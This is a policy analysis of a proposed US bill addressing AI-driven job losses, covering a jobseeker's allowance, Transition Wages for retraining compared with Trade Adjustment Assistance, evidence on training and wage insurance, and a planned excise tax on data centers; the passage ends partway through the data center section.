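Suppose a driver for a ride-hailing app earns $800 a week before expenses, until driverless cars take most of her passengers. If her state treats her as a contractor, she currently gets no unemployment benefits. Under the 2025 bill, what she received would depend on whether she counted as an employee and on how high unemployment was. In the table, her state's average weekly wage is set at $1,200, high enough that no maximum reduces her payments.

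| Situation | Weekly payment | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor, present law | $0 | $0 |
| Contractor, 2025 bill | $250 | $6,500 |
| Contractor, 2025 bill, unemployment above 7.5% | $582 | $15,132 |
| Employee, 2025 bill | $600 | $15,600 |

The employee's $600 is the regular benefit of 75 percent of wages. The $582 comes from a supplement for people with a documented history of self-employment. It would raise the allowance to 1.4 percent of the previous tax year's earnings or two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, whichever is less. For earnings of $41,600 a year, 1.4 percent is $582, about 73 percent of her weekly income.

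With unemployment at 4 percent, the driver would get no supplement, so passing the employee test would be worth $350 a week to her. The company would have good reason to dispute her status, because it would owe payroll taxes on all its drivers in the state if she won. She might wait months for a decision, but she could apparently draw the allowance of $250 a week in the meantime, because the 2025 text reduces it only for people who are receiving unemployment benefits.

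Gig workers also rarely lose all their work at once. The app may offer the driver fewer trips. The 2025 bill covers people who are "partially employed, including self-employment," so she would not have to stop driving before she applied. But a slow decline in her income would shrink her supplement in a later recession. If her income had fallen to $20,000 in the tax year before her claim, 1.4 percent of it would be $280, only $30 more than the basic allowance.

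### A graduate who has never been hired

A 22-year-old with an accounting degree who has never held a job could not get regular benefits in any state, even after months of applying to firms without an offer. The rest of the workers bill would not change that. Its 75 percent rate applies to past wages, which this graduate doesn't have, extended benefits follow regular ones, and Transition Wages are for people whose jobs have disappeared.

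The allowance would pay this graduate $250 a week for up to 26 weeks, or at most $6,500. Parents' income would not count for a graduate who files a separate tax return, because the limit applies to the applicant's own income. The supplement for the self-employed would not be available even in a severe recession.

This case could become the more common one if AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, which is how researchers explain the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. A program that requires a lost job would then miss most of the people affected, however generous its benefits. Section 401 therefore addresses the best-supported effect of AI so far more directly than the much longer parts of the bill on layoffs do.

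The allowance would give the graduate more time to look for work, but it would not add accounting jobs, and it would end after six months unless unemployment was high. It could make the problem more visible, however, because a graduate who has to keep contacting employers to receive $250 a week still counts as unemployed.

It is unclear how long the graduate could hold out for an accounting job. Under the 2025 bill, work is unsuitable if it "is not within the individual's experience, training, or physical capability." If that means work the person is unable to do, the graduate would have to accept a café job. If it means work outside the field the person trained for, the graduate could refuse the café job and keep the allowance. The Secretary of Labor would probably have to settle the question by setting standards, which could change from one administration to the next.

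### Paying people who have not paid in

Critics can object that insurance should pay only those who have paid premiums. Applied literally, that rule would also exclude regular benefits in most states, because only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania collect unemployment contributions from workers. In other states employers pay, although workers may bear part of the cost through lower wages. Still, unemployment taxes were paid on a laid-off clerk's job, while nobody paid them for the graduate or the self-employed driver.

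The 2025 bill partly reflects this difference. The allowance would be lower than most regular benefits, and federal money would pay for it rather than employers' contributions to state accounts. It is closer to public assistance for people looking for work than to insurance.

Britain similarly combines insurance and assistance. *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament, describes a planned unemployment insurance benefit that would pay a higher rate for a limited time to people who have paid into the system. Low-income households, including those of self-employed people, can claim Universal Credit, which is means-tested. Wyden's allowance would require no contributions and, with an income limit of $184,500, little evidence of need, so a graduate with rich parents would get as much as one with nobody to help them.

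Free coverage for contractors could also reward companies for using them. Companies pay unemployment tax on their employees, but federal taxpayers would fund the allowance for contractors. The ABC test would limit this advantage, so removing the test from the bill to satisfy gig companies would also weaken the case for the allowance.

### Checking who should be paid

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which covered the self-employed, lost large sums to fraud. *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), a New York Post op-ed from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, accuses Wyden of trying to revive the program. The op-ed appeared in May, before the October draft. It quotes New Jersey's labor commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, who told lawmakers in 2023, "Don't ever pass a program like PUA again." His warning deserves weight because he ran the program and did so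 in a state led by Democrats.

The allowance's basic payment is the same for everyone, so a state would not have to work out what a driver used to earn in order to set it, which was a problem in the pandemic program. The state would need past earnings only to calculate the supplement, which relies on tax returns, and to enforce the income limit. Current earnings would be harder to check, since a driver who says she has no work on one app may be working on another.

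Identity theft could be easier than it was in the pandemic program's later months. Applicants then had to prove past work, but the allowance is meant for people who may have none, so a thief would not need to invent a business or an employer. A false claim could bring in up to $6,500, less than the $600 weekly supplement alone could add in 2020. But the October draft's section titles mention no new identity checks, and states would be paying with federal money, so they would lose less from a false claim than they do with regular benefits.

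The op-ed instead proposes merging 70 existing safety-net programs, worth more than $115 billion a year, into a grant that states could use for needs such as retraining and relocation. A fixed sum would limit losses from fraud and give states a reason to spend carefully. But the grant would not grow when job losses surged, and people already depend on the programs it would replace.

A harder problem is telling a discouraged applicant from someone who does not want a job. Regular unemployment insurance helps screen out the latter by requiring claimants to have worked recently and lost the job through no fault of their own. The 2025 bill sets neither condition for the allowance, so someone who quit without good cause could apparently claim it. The remaining evidence would be a list of employers contacted, but a person can apply for jobs without trying to get them, and the rule against refusing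 work does not affect someone who never gets an offer.

The low payment limits the incentive to claim the allowance instead of working. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays $290 a week, and many states require much more, so few people who could easily find full-time work would be better off on $250 a week. The 26-week limit also caps the total each person can draw.

These safeguards are weaker for people who never wanted full-time work. The 2025 bill treats anyone available for at least eight hours a week as available for work. A full-time college student who looked for a weekend job could apparently draw $125 a week, or $3,250 over 26 weeks, and so could a retiree with a comfortable pension. Neither fits the description of a worker left out by gaps in unemployment insurance, and such people could greatly outnumber unemployed gig workers. Congress could exclude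 most of them by requiring recent work, recent graduation or a recent return from caring for family, though states would then have more documents to check.

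## Transition Wages for workers who retrain

Transition Wages would go to people who qualify for unemployment benefits but need more time than those benefits allow to learn a new occupation. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake interviewed, likes the proposal because he sees rebuilding a career as a different problem from finding another job. He thinks extra income during a course could keep families from draining their retirement savings, going into debt or taking much worse jobs out of desperation.

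Federal law already bars states from denying regular benefits to people because they are in state-approved training, so a dismissed claims clerk can study full-time instead of applying for jobs. But the training does not usually extend the clerk's benefits. Title III of the Senate draft would add income support for longer courses (section 301) and a pilot scholarship program (section 302).

### From application to last payment

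The Senate Finance Committee release describes Transition Wages in one sentence, as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption" who pursue education and retraining for higher-paying jobs. Neither the release nor Blake's article explains who would decide that AI had displaced a worker, what evidence the decision would require or how much the program would pay each week.

The closest federal precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supported workers who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved production abroad. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The table compares its rules with the details of Transition Wages in Wyden's release and Blake's article.

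| Step | Transition Wages | Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Workers displaced by AI, or by "technological change" in Blake's wording | Workers at a firm where trade contributed importantly to layoffs |
| Who decides | Not disclosed | The Labor Department certified a group of workers, then the state checked each person |
| Proof | Not disclosed | Company records and surveys of the company's customers |
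| Courses | Education and retraining for higher-paying jobs | Courses the state approved, with a reasonable expectation of work afterward |
| Weekly payment | Not disclosed | Generally the same as the worker's unemployment benefit |
| End of payments | After 26 weeks or two years, depending on the account | At the limit on weeks, or earlier if the worker found a job or left the course |

Under the trade program, workers, their union, their employer or a state official first petitioned the Labor Department, which had 40 days to decide whether to certify the workers as a group. If it did, each worker applied to the state for training and a weekly allowance. The department judged the cause of the layoffs once for the whole group, so the state only had to check simpler facts, such as how long each person had worked there.

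Whether the program covers job losses from AI alone or from all technological change could affect many people. A supermarket that installs self-checkout machines displaces cashiers with technology, but usually not with AI. If the program covered only AI, officials would have to decide which software counts. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Old software for scheduling deliveries might fit that definition. Covering all technological change would avoid disputes over what counts as AI, but would make the program larger.

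If "higher-paying" is a requirement for courses, someone who earned $1,200 a week would need a course that leads to a job paying more than $62,400 a year. Many people who have lost a well-paid office job could not find such a course. The trade program required only a reasonable expectation of a job. Transition Wages could use the lists states already keep of training providers that can receive federal job-training money, but a provider being listed does not show that a particular student will find work.

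Small rules about when payments stop can also determine whether someone finishes a course. The trade program kept paying during breaks of up to 30 days but not longer ones, so a student could go without income during a three-month summer vacation.

### Help with tuition

Workers who can pay their rent with income support may still be unable to afford tuition. Blake, citing Roll Call, describes the pilot as tuition assistance for workers enrolled in job-training programs. Full-time tuition at a local community college averages about $4,000 a year, or five weeks of benefits at $800 a week.

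Low-income students can get federal Pell Grants, but the application uses income from two years earlier. Someone who lost a $62,400 job in June 2028 and enrolled that fall would report a full year's pay from 2026. A college can adjust the figure after a job loss, but it decides case by case. A scholarship for displaced workers could avoid this problem by basing eligibility on job loss instead of past income. As a pilot, though, it would probably reach only some places or a limited number of people, so most workers could not count on it when choosing a course.

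### Twenty-six weeks or two years

The public accounts conflict on how long Transition Wages would last. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, then cites Roll Call for income support of up to two years. She presents these as separate provisions, but both figures probably describe the same program, because Title III has only one section on income support.

They would fit together if Roll Call counted all the benefits a worker could draw, including those before Transition Wages. At the highest unemployment step in the 2025 bill, a worker could get 26 weeks of regular benefits and 52 weeks of extended benefits. With 26 weeks of Transition Wages, the total is

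26 + 52 + 26 = 104 weeks,

or two years. If the 52 weeks in press accounts of the October draft already include regular benefits, the total is only 78 weeks, and this explanation fails. The match may also be a coincidence, because section 301 could allow two years of Transition Wages for long courses.

The next table shows the 26-week version for the Alabama worker who had earned $1,200 a week and would get $800 under the workers bill. The extended benefits come from the 2025 bill, and the figure for Transition Wages, also $800, is an assumption.

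| Unemployment rate | Regular benefits | Extended benefits | Transition Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Weeks 1–26 | None | Weeks 27–52 | $41,600 |
| 5.5% | Weeks 1–26 | Weeks 27–39 | Weeks 40–65 | $52,000 |
| 8.5% | Weeks 1–26 | Weeks 27–78 | Weeks 79–104 | $83,200 |

The table leaves out the 13 extra weeks that the 2025 bill could add after a sharp rise in unemployment. It also assumes that Transition Wages come on top of extended benefits, as Blake's word "additional" suggests. The trade program, by contrast, subtracted regular and extended benefits from its basic allowance, so workers with longer extended benefits got less of the allowance. A similar rule for Transition Wages would lower the totals at 5.5 and 8.5 percent.

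Suppose the Alabama worker loses her job at the start of June and begins a two-year degree in radiography in late August. At 4 percent unemployment, her 52 weeks of support would end the following June, halfway through the degree. Two years of support would last until she graduated. If the two-year figure applies only in a severe recession, she would need savings, a loan or a part-time job to finish the degree in normal times. A course of nine months or less would fit within the 52 weeks if she started it soon after the layoff.

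### Proving that AI caused a job loss

Officials often could not tell which workers lost their jobs to AI, even with full access to a company's records. For example, a call center that needs one agent for every 1,000 calls a month might install AI software that lets each agent handle 1,200, just as a business slowdown reduces calls by 10 percent.

| Situation | Calls a month | Calls per agent | Agents needed |
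|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120,000 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Software only | 120,000 | 1,200 | 100 |
| Fewer calls only | 108,000 | 1,000 | 108 |
| Both | 108,000 | 1,200 | 90 |

The call center cuts 30 jobs. The software alone would have cut 20, and the fall in calls alone would have cut 12. These add up to more than 30 because the two causes overlap. It is fair to attribute 18 to 20 of the cuts to the software, but there is no way to tell which agents those were, so the program would have to cover all 30 or none. The trade program required only that trade be an important cause of a job loss, even if another cause mattered as much or more. A similar rule for AI would cover all 30 agents, including ten or so who would have lost their jobs anyway.

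Other cases depend on what "displaced by AI" means. A company might lay off its marketing staff to free up money for data centers, even though no software does their work. A translation agency might close because its clients now use AI tools, even though the agency never bought any. Trade officials faced a similar problem when a factory lost orders to foreign competitors, but they could check import statistics and ask the factory's customers where they now bought. Officials judging AI claims could not rely on customs data, which does not record the work that companies hand over to AI.

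AI is for now mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating them, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), which summarizes a bill to make public-sector data on AI's effects easier to use. If so, simple cases in which software takes over a whole job will be the minority. Better data could show which occupations are shrinking, but not why a particular person lost a job.

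### Certifying employers, certifying occupations or helping everyone displaced

Congress could base eligibility for Transition Wages on the worker's employer, as in the trade program, or on a list of occupations that AI is shrinking. It could also cover everyone whose job is permanently gone, whatever the cause. The table shows how each approach would treat five people who lose their jobs in the same month. For this example, the list of occupations includes claims clerks and translators, but not cooks or machinists.

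| Worker | Did AI cost the job? | Certify employers | Certify occupations | Help all displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk whose insurer replaces her with AI | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Translator whose small agency loses its clients to AI | Yes | Probably missed | Covered | Covered |
| Cook at the insurer, which closes its half-empty office | Yes, indirectly | Covered | Missed | Covered |
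| Claims clerk whose insurer fails after a hurricane | No | Not covered | Wrongly included | Covered |
| Machinist whose factory moves abroad | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Certifying employers ties support most closely to the cause of a layoff, but it depends on what they disclose. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation contributed, and in the first months none said it had. A company gains nothing from saying yes on that form and may attract bad publicity. Transition Wages would reverse this incentive, because blaming AI could get a company's former staff months of extra support at no cost to the company. Unless certification also raised the employer's taxes, neither the company nor its former staff would have much reason to dispute a weak claim.

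It also works poorly for small workplaces. The translator's agency may have had three employees and closed before anyone thought of filing a petition. Even if someone filed one, officials would have to find the agency's former clients and ask why they left.

A list of occupations would be quicker to use, since a state would only have to check the claimant's previous job, but it would be hard to draw up. Researchers' exposure scores measure which tasks AI could do, not which workers employers have dismissed, and employment figures show a decline only after many people have lost their jobs.

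The list would also cover many job losses unrelated to AI. Employers lay off or discharge about 1 percent of US workers each month. At that rate, an occupation with 3 million workers, such as customer service, would have about 360,000 layoffs and discharges a year without AI. If AI added 100,000, it would cause only about one in five of the total. Covering the other workers would cost less than their number suggests, however, because many would find work before their regular benefits ran out, and others would not want to retrain.

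If all displaced workers were eligible, officials would not have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. They would still have to separate permanent losses from temporary layoffs, but they have experience with that because federal job-training law already covers laid-off workers who are unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation. The Economic Policy Institute favors this broader principle and wants to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

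The drawback is the number of people involved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million workers with at least three years in their jobs who lost them between 2021 and 2023 because of closures, lack of work or abolished positions. That is almost 870,000 a year, about six times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping ones, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

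But a program can target its spending without asking about AI. Retraining is worth paying for when a worker's old occupation has too few openings. If insurers everywhere need fewer clerks, both claims clerks in the table will have the same trouble finding another job, whatever caused their layoffs. Whether AI caused a layoff is only a rough guide to whether openings are scarce, and it is harder to establish.

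Congress used such a test in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, which rewarded states that adopted certain reforms to unemployment insurance. One option was to offer at least 26 more weeks of benefits to people who had used up their regular benefits and were training for an occupation in high demand. They had to come from a declining occupation or have lost their job in a permanent cutback at their workplace, but nobody had to prove what had caused the decline. This rule would cover all five people in the table if they enrolled in suitable training.

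Wyden's release limits Transition Wages to workers displaced by AI disruption, which suggests a narrower program. On that reading, the second claims clerk and the machinist would not qualify. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the draft would certify employers or occupations, or have states judge each worker's claim.

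## Whether retraining aid has worked before, and the alternatives

Transition Wages rest on the idea that displaced workers will find better jobs if they have an income while they train. Trade Adjustment Assistance applied the same idea to people who lost their jobs to imports. The most convincing study of that program found that it raised participants' earnings for several years, but the program reached only a small share of the people it was meant for. Experiments with other federal job training have been less encouraging. For older workers, topping up the pay from a new job may be a better use of the money than retraining.

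### Who got help from Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created the program in 1962, at President Kennedy's urging, as part of a law to lower tariffs. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and officials read this rule strictly. They approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). Congress loosened the test in 1974, but access still depended heavily on who was in charge.

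| Period | Certification |
|---|---|
| 1962 to late 1969 | No petitions approved |
| Late 1970s | 65% approved |
| 1980 | 81% approved, covering nearly 700,000 workers |
| 1981 and 1982 | Less than 15% approved, under a new administration that wanted to end the program |
| Fiscal year 2010 | About 280,000 workers certified, after Congress opened the program to service workers |

Once the Labor Department certified a group of workers, the state got their names from the employer and wrote to them. A certification usually covered layoffs from one year before the petition to two years after the decision, so colleagues who lost their jobs later did not need a new petition. Many people still waited months or years after a layoff before getting any help.

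Between 2004 and 2006, the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Part of the problem was that officials put more effort into screening out ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. A strict test of whether AI caused a layoff would give the officials running Transition Wages the same incentive.

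Congress also had to renew the program periodically, and its supporters there usually won renewal by trading votes on tariffs and trade agreements. When those bargains broke down, Congress let the program lapse in 2022. People already certified can still use it, but the Trump administration has proposed ending it.

### Two evaluations with opposite results

The Labor Department commissioned a national evaluation that compared participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits but were not eligible for the program. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) summarize it in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 workers for longer and found much more favorable results.

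| | National evaluation | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar unemployment claimants | Similar workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| During training | Lower employment and earnings | About $10,000 less income |
| Later earnings | $3,300 lower in the fourth year, or about equal, depending on the comparison group | About $50,000 higher in total after ten years |
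| Costs and benefits | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant | Return of 0% to 9.1% a year |

The national evaluation compared participants with two groups. In the fourth year, participants earned $3,300 less than similar claimants overall, but about the same as claimants who had used up their benefits. The first group includes people who found work quickly and would never have needed long-term help, which makes the program look worse. The second group excludes those people, which probably makes the program look better. Participants' total income over the four years was lower than either group's, even with the program's payments included.

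In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen (2013) took the evaluation as more evidence that the program was ineffective and costly. D'Amico and Schochet were more cautious, noting that the benefits would exceed the costs if the program had made trade agreements even slightly easier to pass. That argument applies poorly to AI, because companies do not need Congress's permission to adopt it.

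Hyman's method relies on an accident of administration. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did. Suppose one approves 80 percent and another 50 percent, and that chance decides who gets which petition. If the first investigator's workers go on to earn $15,000 more on average, the extra approvals must account for the difference:

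Value of an approval = $15,000 / (0.80 − 0.50) = $50,000

About a third of the actual gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In regions with high unemployment, the program also made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market. But the yearly gain shrank over time, and after ten years workers with and without the program earned the same.

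The two studies' results differ partly because of timing. The national evaluation followed people laid off shortly before the Great Recession. Many trainees finished their courses when few employers were hiring, while the comparison group could look for work earlier. A four-year follow-up also captures most of the cost of a long course but little of the return.

The other likely reason is that people who enter a program may have worse prospects than people who look the same in the data. For example, a machinist may sign up because he knows no other factory nearby will hire him. This matters less in Hyman's study, because workers did not choose their investigator. But its result applies most directly to borderline petitions, since any investigator would approve an obviously strong one and deny an obviously weak one.

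Hyman's study is therefore the better guide to whether the program raised earnings. It does not show that the gains exceeded the costs, because its range of estimated returns starts at zero, the point at which the extra earnings only just cover the cost of training, income support and lost work. Hyman considers the range a lower bound, partly because not everyone whose petition succeeded used the program.

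### Experiments with job training

A large experiment tested federally funded training for low-income adults and displaced workers under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. In 28 areas, researchers randomly divided people at public job centers into three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get that help and money for training.

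Jacobs (2025) reports in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that the personal help raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect on either in the first 30 months. An earlier experiment, from 1987 to 1992, tested training for disadvantaged people under the Job Training Partnership Act. Jacobs describes the gains that appeared as generally short-lived.

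The courses in the later experiment may still have helped the people who took them. Thirty months is a short time to judge a long course, and many people who got no money from the program found training elsewhere. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the government's offer to pay for training, which is smaller than the full effect of the training itself. That is still a fair test of a scholarship program, which would also pay for some courses that people would have taken anyway.

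Training for particular industries has a better record. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of roughly 12 to 34 percent after training. Leibenluft writes that these programs usually pick occupations with strong local demand, work closely with employers, teach both technical and workplace skills, and help people find jobs. The Century Foundation recommends paying for child care and transportation so that students can get to class and finish the program.

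The subject of a course matters too. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) found that among displaced workers at community colleges in Washington State, a year of technical, math or science courses raised later earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while less technical courses had little or no effect. In the trade program, only 37 percent of trainees found work in the field they had trained for, and those who did fared better than the rest. Letting any approved course count would probably give poor value.

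The best results may be hard to repeat on a national scale. Industry programs usually screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, and the trials mostly involved low-wage workers, who had more room to improve their pay than a laid-off software developer. Jacobs also points out that training may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. If a hospital would have filled its 50 technician openings anyway, 50 new graduates who take those jobs displace 50 other applicants. Total employment rises only if the hospital would otherwise have left some of the jobs empty.

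Local programs can also adapt. When automation cost jobs at the meatpacker Armour & Company in the 1960s, a fund created through collective bargaining helped the workers. Leibenluft writes that the fund's leaders learned from early failures and combined retraining with help moving to other jobs. Such changes would be harder to make in a federal program with fixed rules for every state.

### Whether new skills will last

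Third Way, a center-left think tank, calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption". New skills protect workers less when the same technology can soon do the new job too. Jacobs finds that workers often retrain from one occupation at risk of automation into another, because training providers must guess what skills employers will want in several years.

Transportation is one of the most common fields for federally funded training, along with health care. A truck driving course is short and can lead straight to a job, but driverless trucks may eliminate that job. Computer support jobs may also be at risk from automation. Trainees at Per Scholas, which prepares people for such jobs, had some of the largest earnings gains in the trials of industry programs, but those trials took place before language models could handle many support requests.

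The faster skills lose their value, the less time a worker has to recover the cost of a course. For example, a displaced worker who could start a job at $900 a week now, or at $1,150 after training, would earn $13,000 more a year with the training. The table counts only lost wages as a cost, leaving out tuition and income support, and assumes for simplicity that both courses lead to the same pay.

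| Course | Wages lost during the course | Time to recover them |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months (39 weeks) | $35,100 | 2.7 years |
| Two years (104 weeks) | $93,600 | 7.2 years |

If AI made the new skill obsolete after five years, only the short course would have paid off. But short courses may teach skills that go out of date sooner. Hyman found that the gains from the trade program faded only in states where training was brief, and he attributes this to skills becoming obsolete. The gains from longer training may last longer, but they have to last much longer to justify the cost.

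Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that retraining may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor across most of the economy. With unemployment at 4 percent, the economy is still far from that point. For now, retraining can lead to job openings, but it is hard to choose an occupation that will still have them when the course ends.

### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

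Wage insurance avoids that difficulty because it pays people who have already found work. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that past safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle. Wage insurance also answers this objection, because its payments start when a worker takes a job, which is when unemployment benefits stop.

The trade program offered a version to workers aged 50 and over, for whom a long course might not pay off before retirement. Under its 2002 rules, the payment covered up to half the drop in pay for up to two years:

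Weekly payment = (former wage − new wage) / 2, up to $10,000 in total

A worker over 50 who had earned $1,200 a week and took a job at $900 would receive a payment of $150 a week and reach the $10,000 limit in the 67th week. The next table shows how much more that worker would have each week, before taxes, by taking the job instead of drawing unemployment benefits in Alabama.

| Unemployment benefit | Gain without wage insurance | Gain with wage insurance |
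|---|---|---|
| $275 (Alabama now) | $625 | $775 |
| $800 (workers bill) | $100 | $250 |

Wage insurance would therefore offset some of the disincentive that higher benefits create. It would do much less to offset a permanent loss of pay. If the worker stayed at $900 a week for ten years, they would lose $156,000 in total, and the program would cover $10,000 of that.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested the program by comparing workers just over 50 with workers just under 50, who were too young to qualify. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. According to Leibenluft's summary, eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the two years after the layoff, but the effect later faded to zero. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years. The government got back more than it spent, even before counting any savings on programs such as disability insurance.

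This is stronger evidence than Congress has for most forms of retraining, but it comes from a small program for older workers. Few eligible people used wage insurance when it began, and in the Great Recession many who were interested could not find a job. Younger workers might also do better to train than to take the first lower-paid job they find. If every displaced worker could get wage insurance, employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the difference. The trade program was too small to show whether this would happen.

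It also had an income limit, which for most of the program's history was $50,000 a year in the new job. A claims clerk whose pay fell from $1,500 to $1,000 a week would earn $52,000 a year and get nothing. A version for office workers displaced by AI would need a higher limit.

The economist Robert Litan has long supported wage insurance. Brookings (2016) quotes his view that it gets people onto a new earnings path quickly and is "targeted and inexpensive". His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) proposes a new form of protection against disruption from AI and estimates its cost.

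Under the trade program's formula, wage insurance alone might cost roughly $4.4 billion a year, before any savings on unemployment benefits or gains in tax revenue. This estimate assumes that half of the roughly 870,000 workers displaced each year from jobs they had held for at least three years would take lower-paid work and draw the full $10,000. The total is about a tenth of what regular unemployment benefits cost at mid-2026 claim levels, but it could be several times higher if AI displaced many more people.

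### What unemployment insurance cannot do

The workers bill has no separate wage insurance program. Apart from its support for retraining, it mostly improves unemployment insurance, which Equitable Growth considers necessary but not enough. Benefits do not give workers new skills or change which jobs are available. If people with similar skills lost their jobs in several industries at once, they would compete for the same openings and take longer to find work.

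Equitable Growth wants benefits that are higher, last longer and are easier to get, but believes even an improved system would fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. The next table shows the problems and what the workers bill would do about them, using the 2025 bill's rules for the jobseeker's allowance and extended benefits.

| Problem | Response in the workers bill | What would remain |
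|---|---|---|
| Workers who do not qualify | Wider coverage and a jobseeker's allowance | The allowance is only $250 a week for most people |
| Low benefits | 75% of former pay, with higher state maximums | High earners still get a smaller share of their pay |
| Long job searches | At least 26 weeks, and more when unemployment is high | No extra weeks at 4% unemployment for people who do not train |
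| Skills no longer in demand | Transition Wages and scholarships | The result depends on the courses |
| Lower pay in the next job | No wage insurance program | The whole loss |
| Too few jobs | Benefits that support spending | No direct creation of jobs |

The bill as written addresses the first three problems fairly well, although benefits help only people who apply. Equitable Growth's criticism applies to the largest parts of the bill, Titles I and II, which would pay displaced workers more and sometimes for longer without changing what kind of work they could get. It does not apply to the bill's support for retraining, which goes beyond unemployment insurance.

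The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* starts from the same uncertainty but rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" in favor of a general safety net that works whatever causes the next wave of layoffs. The trade program's history supports opening aid to workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. But a general program can still offer more than cash, and Leibenluft proposes strong support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual harm.

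The cheapest addition might be personal help finding work. Equitable Growth suggests restoring the close link that unemployment insurance once had with the Employment Service, a New Deal agency that matched people with jobs and offered counseling. In the Workforce Investment Act experiment, one-on-one help raised earnings but money for training did not. In the trade program, people who had a career assessment before choosing a course were also more likely to find work in their new field. Wyden's short description of Transition Wages mentions education and retraining but not counseling.

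None of this would be enough if AI left the economy with too few jobs for years. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) therefore proposes two tiers of support. The first would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, an income guarantee, would become the main support if joblessness became widespread and lasting. The workers bill has no equivalent of the second tier, since even its jobseeker's allowance would eventually run out.

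## The excise tax on data centers and the tax breaks to be withdrawn

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists both parts of the data center tax draft, the excise tax and the withdrawal of tax breaks, among governments' options.

Most of what is known about the design comes from a five-page August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. The committee's October release confirms both parts of the plan but repeats few of the details. The rules and thresholds below therefore come from the white paper, and Wyden may have changed any of them in the October draft.

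| Subject | White paper, August | Release, October 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Ideas for public comment | Draft legislative text |
| Who pays the excise tax | Data center operators | Data center operators |
| What the tax applies to | Gross receipts of US data centers | Not stated |
| Rate | "Low single-digit" | Not stated |
| Bonus depreciation | End it for new data centers | End it |
| Opportunity Zones | Bar their funds from investing in new data centers | End the benefits |
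| Research credit | Not listed | End it |
| Real estate investment trusts | End favorable treatment of rent from new data centers | Not listed |

The research credit is the only clear addition. In August, the staff had already noted that other incentives might no longer be appropriate for data centers either. Real estate investment trusts may still be in the draft, because the release introduces its list of tax breaks with "such as", so the list is not complete.

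### Which data centers the tax would cover

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff took their definition of a data center from a 2007 energy efficiency law. It covers any facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The facility can be a separate building or part of a larger one, if that part has its own cooling. The definition does not mention AI, so a site that stores family photos or streams films would qualify just as one that trains language models would. Officials would therefore not need to measure how much of a building's work is AI, which Senator Mark Warner's July bill would require.

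Such a broad definition would also catch the server room of a law firm, so the staff proposed three exemptions:

- internet infrastructure
- small corporate IT departments that a business owns directly to serve its own workforce, if it does not sell AI, cloud computing or similar services
- small local data center operators, if they do not sell to a hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that build and run data centers on the largest scale)

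The next table applies them to some invented cases.

| Facility | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's site for training AI models | Taxable |
| A law firm's server room | Exempt |
| A small bank's data center, which runs its customers' accounts | Unclear, because it serves customers as well as staff |
| A small firm that rents server space to local businesses | Exempt |
| The same firm after it rents space to a hyperscaler | Taxable |
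| A building where internet providers connect their networks | Probably exempt |

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson wrote *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (2026) for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower business taxes. They point out that Wyden had not defined "internet infrastructure" or small local operators. The wording could matter a great deal. For example, video companies keep copies of popular films on servers close to their viewers. Those servers store data, as a data center does, but they also keep traffic off the long-distance network, as internet infrastructure does.

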